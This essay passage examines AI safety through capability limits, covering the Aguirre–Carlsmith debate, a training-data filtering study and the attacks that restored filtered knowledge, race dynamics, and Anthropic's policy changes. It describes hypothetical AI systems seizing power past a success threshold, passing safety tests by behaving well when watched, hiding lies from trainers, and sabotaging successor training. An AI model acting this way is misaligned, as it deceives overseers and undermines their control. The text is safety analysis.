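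Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little without AGI. He argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists already exist and could do more with powerful tools. He admits that some medical advances would take longer, and considers this a real drawback. But if AGI has some unique benefit, he thinks people could get it later, once they knew how to build AGI safely.

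Carlsmith replied in a March 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He agrees that there may be many ways to build useful systems that are narrow, less agentic or more myopic, and that such systems could in principle provide many of the same benefits. He therefore warns against treating AI capability as a single scale on which the only choice is whether to go further. But he guesses that the trade-offs will "bite harder" than supporters of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope, and he cautions advocates of restraint against playing them down.

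Carlsmith's earlier arguments suggest that the losses would fall on work that combines many skills, changes often or offers little training data. The success of general-purpose models supports him, but it doesn't refute Aguirre, whose rule permits a general and highly capable system as long as people closely direct it. Their disagreement is therefore largely about autonomy. Aguirre's physicists may lose little if human experts have time to direct the tools and check the results, but if the experts' time limits progress, much of the potential benefit will go unrealised.

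### Removing abilities from a general model

When general training is the cheapest way to build a specialist, the developer must find a way to leave some abilities out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one method, which was to filter the training data of language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), after removing documents related to biological threats. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. In another, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the final-stage data and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

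The researchers tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that stood in for dangerous information. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also added a format in which the model assessed each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

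They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. One such safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle, since the collection of datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make.

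The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and such a passage.

This experiment tested dangerous knowledge, not power-seeking. The models were fairly weak, had no training in following instructions, and answered questions without acting as agents. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models more robust. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a developer might keep a cancer-research AI from learning particular hacking techniques, but would have more trouble keeping it from learning persuasion, which it could pick up from almost any record of a conversation.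 Filtering would probably be even less effective against an inclination to seek power.

### Abilities that develop during use

A system that starts out narrow must also stay narrow. If Carlsmith's contractor, Bob, learns to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to steal, even though his desire for money hasn't grown. Practical PS-alignment may therefore require designers to control how much a system's inputs can improve its capabilities.

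Carlsmith thinks preventing new abilities is easier if the variables that determine a system's responses, such as the weights of a neural network, stay fixed during use. But people may also want systems that learn while they work and remember earlier events. The abilities such a system will develop could be hard to predict, especially if nobody understands well how it works.

The experiment with supplied passages shows that a model's abilities can change even when its weights don't. The filtered model could answer well only when it had the passage, though its weights were the same either way. An agent that can search the web or keep notes could supply itself with information in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can also benefit from this by leaving sensitive knowledge out of a model and giving it access to a database only when it is working for trusted users.

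An AI may gain new abilities without changing its behaviour until one of them makes it willing to seize power. In the earlier example, the specialist hacker had a 0.6% chance of success. If it learns to persuade people as well as the generalist does, its chance rises to 3.6%, which is still below the 10% threshold, so it continues to cooperate. If it then learns to hide money equally well, its chance rises to about 22% and it tries to seize power. Developers who watched only its behaviour would see no change until it learned to hide money, so they would need to test its abilities directly.

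Drexler offers a way to get many of the benefits of learning without letting each system learn by itself. Self-driving cars can send their experience to a central developer, who trains an improved version, tests it and distributes it to every car. A thousand cars can gather as much experience in a day as one car could in almost three years. Between updates, the weights in each car can stay fixed. This works well when many systems do the same job, but less well for an assistant that is useful because it remembers one client's affairs.

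Each update could still introduce a dangerous ability. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem, because a system can be PS-aligned in his sense even if a more capable version of it would not be. The old version's good behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the new version will behave well, and the developer has to establish this again before each release.

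## Competition and the pressure to build more capable systems

Carlsmith raises a general problem for any strategy that relies on limiting capabilities. He expects strong incentives to keep making the best systems more capable, so a safety method that works only below some level of capability will become outdated once the best systems pass that level. A laboratory might show convincingly that a narrow or myopic system is safe, but the result would matter little if customers and governments had already moved on to systems that were neither narrow nor myopic.

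### Using limited systems to find better methods

Limited systems could still be useful for a while. Developers could make some fairly advanced systems safe by keeping them specialised or leaving out planning, and then use them to look for safety methods that work for more capable systems. Carlsmith thinks developers will probably have to automate safety research anyway, as AI development becomes more automated.

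Carlsmith also points out that developers who ask limited AI systems for a plan may not get an adequate one. They might then build more capable systems and ask those, with the same result, and continue until they reached or exceeded the highest level of capability they could keep safe.

The main question is whether finding a way to keep more capable systems safe takes more capability than developers can safely allow. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that existing limits work up to level 5. If a level 4 system can devise a method that works up to level 8, developers can adopt it and repeat the process. If only a level 6 system can devise one, they would have to trust the research of a system they can't yet make safe. Nobody knows which case is real, and even in the first, the research takes time, during which other developers may build more capable systems.

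### Why developers might keep going

Carlsmith worries more about systems that look good enough to deploy than about ones that plainly misbehave in testing. He doesn't assume that developers are reckless, since a system that plainly misbehaves isn't useful and failures are expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

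A developer that deploys a risky system gets much of the profit or power but bears only part of the potential harm. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, though he notes that a bad enough AI failure could quickly kill the people responsible, whereas emitters bear little of the harm from their own emissions. But a single deployment may add very little to the total risk. If each of 100 deployments had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), each developer could call its own system fairly safe, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%. Some people would also knowingly risk death for power, national strength or scientific discovery, as many have before.

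Competition can make developers accept more risk than they would like. Time spent on safety slows work on capabilities. A developer with a secure lead might spend that time, but one with a rival close behind may do less safety work. The rival then has a reason to cut its own safety work, which puts more pressure on the first developer, until each has accepted the extra risk or dropped out.

The problem grows with the number of developers, even if most of them are careful. Carlsmith compares it to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction. If ten developers make honest but imprecise estimates of the same danger, the first to deploy is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate. Developers who spend less on safety may also advance faster. The careful ones must then either lower their standards to keep up or leave the most powerful systems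 to the least careful. Carlsmith mentions that responsible developers may also tend to have more resources and talent, which could offset this.

Even without a race, people may find a useful system hard to refuse. Carlsmith imagines scientists who have genetically engineered chimpanzees to be much more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and do intellectual work in return for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but they don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more of what they want. At first the scientists keep them contained. Then a pandemic breaks out, and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. They could also help someone win a senate race or make a billion dollars, and people who refuse their help lose to people who accept it. As more people use them in more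 ways, it would be unsurprising if the chimpanzees eventually had a reason to seize power.

The story assumes that AI systems have dangerous motives, so it is not evidence that they will. It does make it plausible that people would use such systems even if they knew or strongly suspected the danger.

### Technologies that people have held back

Competition doesn't always have these effects. Pharmaceutical companies benefit from being first to market, but Carlsmith sees no general race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum standard. He also gives examples of technologies that people have used less than a simple look at the incentives would suggest. Accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power in countries like the US, though he thinks these reductions may have done more harm than good. Nuclear weapons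 have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

These examples are encouraging, but most involved smaller sacrifices than holding back AI might. Countries that turned away from nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, and human cloning offered no obvious military advantage. The pharmaceutical industry is a closer commercial match, but a capable misaligned AI system might recognise a safety test and behave well to pass it, which a drug can't do in a clinical trial.

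Carlsmith thinks weaker systems will probably misbehave in ways that people notice, and that serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. He thinks this may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the highest levels of government began paying attention to it in the late 1960s, yet climate change was still getting worse in 2021. Developers might also fix only the behaviour they can see. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail.

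In 2021, Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but found practical PS-alignment harder to judge because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. He wrote that specialisation, myopia and other limits "may well prove useful". Even if they can't ensure safety at very high levels of capability, they may help people discover methods that can. But he thought that without full PS-alignment, developers would be playing "an extremely dangerous game" by trying to control agents that would seize power given certain opportunities.

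### Restraining a whole industry

Limiting one system does not limit its successor or a rival's system. Carlsmith has since addressed this wider problem in his essays on capability restraint. In a 2025 essay, he describes each developer as having a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Safety research extends the range, risk evaluation locates its edge, and restraint keeps developers from crossing it. He compares developers to explorers in a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. The explorers have a heat lamp to melt the slime and a weak flashlight to find it, but they must also be able to stand still until the way is clear.

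A developer can exercise restraint on its own, either by using its lead over rivals to slow down and work on safety or by dropping out of the race. Carlsmith calls the first option "burning a lead" in his March 2026 essay. But leads can be short, and if one developer drops out, those that remain could still build dangerous systems.

Carlsmith is most interested in restraint that covers many developers. He has more hope for regulation within one country than for agreements between rival countries, though he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation. An independent body could approve each step in development, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. International agreements are harder because a developer may have to reveal its most valuable technical secrets to show that its next system is safe. The US would hesitate to share these with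 inspectors who might be working for China.

Restraint also delays the benefits of advanced AI. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Assuming safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts humanity's survival or individual lives. He thinks each year of delay could quite easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He worries more that enforcing restraint could concentrate power in one country or project, and that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

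### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people sometimes describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best to go after the stag if the others will too, and to settle for a hare if they won't.

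Carlsmith gives an example with two countries, yours and a rival. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. If humanity survives, the country that built superintelligence first shapes the new global order. If neither rushed, the order is somewhere between the ones the two countries would have created.

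Carlsmith doesn't assign values to these outcomes. Suppose that you value extinction at 0, an order led by your own country at 100, one led by your rival at 40, and the compromise at 70. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first. Your expected results are:

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
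| You rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) / 2 = 33 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether it holds back or rushes. If your rival sees its own position the same way, neither of you has a reason to abandon mutual restraint once you reach it, but neither has a reason to stop racing unless the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, you would do better by rushing whatever your rival did.

Which outcome they reach depends on trust. With these values, holding back is the better choice only if you think your rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. As Carlsmith warns, a country that assumes its rival will race may therefore help cause the race.

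The result also depends on how each government values a world led by its rival. If the compromise is always worth the average of a world led by its own country and one led by its rival, a government does best to match its rival's restraint only when it values the rival-led world at more than a ninth of the world led by its own country. Governments that see defeat as almost as bad as extinction are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The pause must also reduce the risk enough. If it lowered the risk only to 30% instead of 10%, mutual restraint would be worth 49, slightly less than rushing alone.

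Carlsmith acknowledges that real actors may behave worse than either game suggests, because some may not believe in the danger. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 5% whatever either side does expects a payoff of 95 from rushing alone and only 66.5 from mutual restraint, and it would rush whether or not its rival did.

### How quickly an outsider could catch up

Even countries that trust each other would have to worry about developers outside their agreement. Governments can monitor advanced chips and large data centres much more easily than they can monitor research into better algorithms, which allow a developer to achieve the same results with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every 8 months. If the leader pauses, an outsider with a fraction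 *f* of its computing power will reach the same level after

8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

An outsider with 10% of the leader's computing power catches up in about 27 months, and one with 1% takes about 53. The estimated halving time is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, so an outsider with 10% might need 17 to 47 months.

The calculation assumes that the outsider starts with algorithms as good as the leader's and never gets more computing power, and that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow this progress if it reduces work on capabilities and the computing power available for experiments. If progress slowed by half, an outsider with 10% of the leader's computing power would need about 53 months. Automated research could instead speed progress up, and the 2024 estimate doesn't account for what AI systems have become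 able to do since then.

An agreement could compensate for better algorithms by lowering its limits on computing power over time. At the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, regulators would have to halve the limit every 8 months to keep capabilities level, reducing it to 1/64 of its original value after four years. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He sees the difficulty of restricting research on algorithms as a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to pauses lasting decades.

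### What developers have done

Two leading companies now say that their safety measures may depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI said in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

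Anthropic went further and withdrew a commitment in February 2026. As PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had originally said that its policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least protected developers would set the pace. This is very close to the pressure Carlsmith described in 2021. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its policy in anticipation of such pressure.

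Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In Carlsmith's terms, the first promise is to burn a lead, and the second is to cooperate in a stag hunt if everyone else does. Neither promise applies when even one close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to race is strongest. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

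Observers disagreed about how much had changed. GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative, but it emphasised in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company was not lowering any existing protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz appreciated Anthropic's honesty but thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments.

Anthropic also anticipates the scaling objection in its July policy. It recommends that developers whose systems could plausibly sabotage important work make a strong argument that the systems won't. At first, this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need some combination of restrictions, monitoring, tests of ability and evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive people. One such argument was already becoming harder to make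 in February, when Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult".

At least one developer has also held back a product. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. About two months later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying that it was more capable than any model it had made generally available before, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5 has the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected partners, but has stricter safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic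 releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic was thus willing to give up sales for a time, but it soon found a way to offer the public a model of the same class. Its safeguards restrict what users can do with the model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues left biological knowledge out during training. The safeguards are also aimed mainly at human misuse, and restricting public access does little to prevent sabotage by misaligned systems. Anthropic thinks that in the near term such sabotage is most likely to be a concern inside major AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained.
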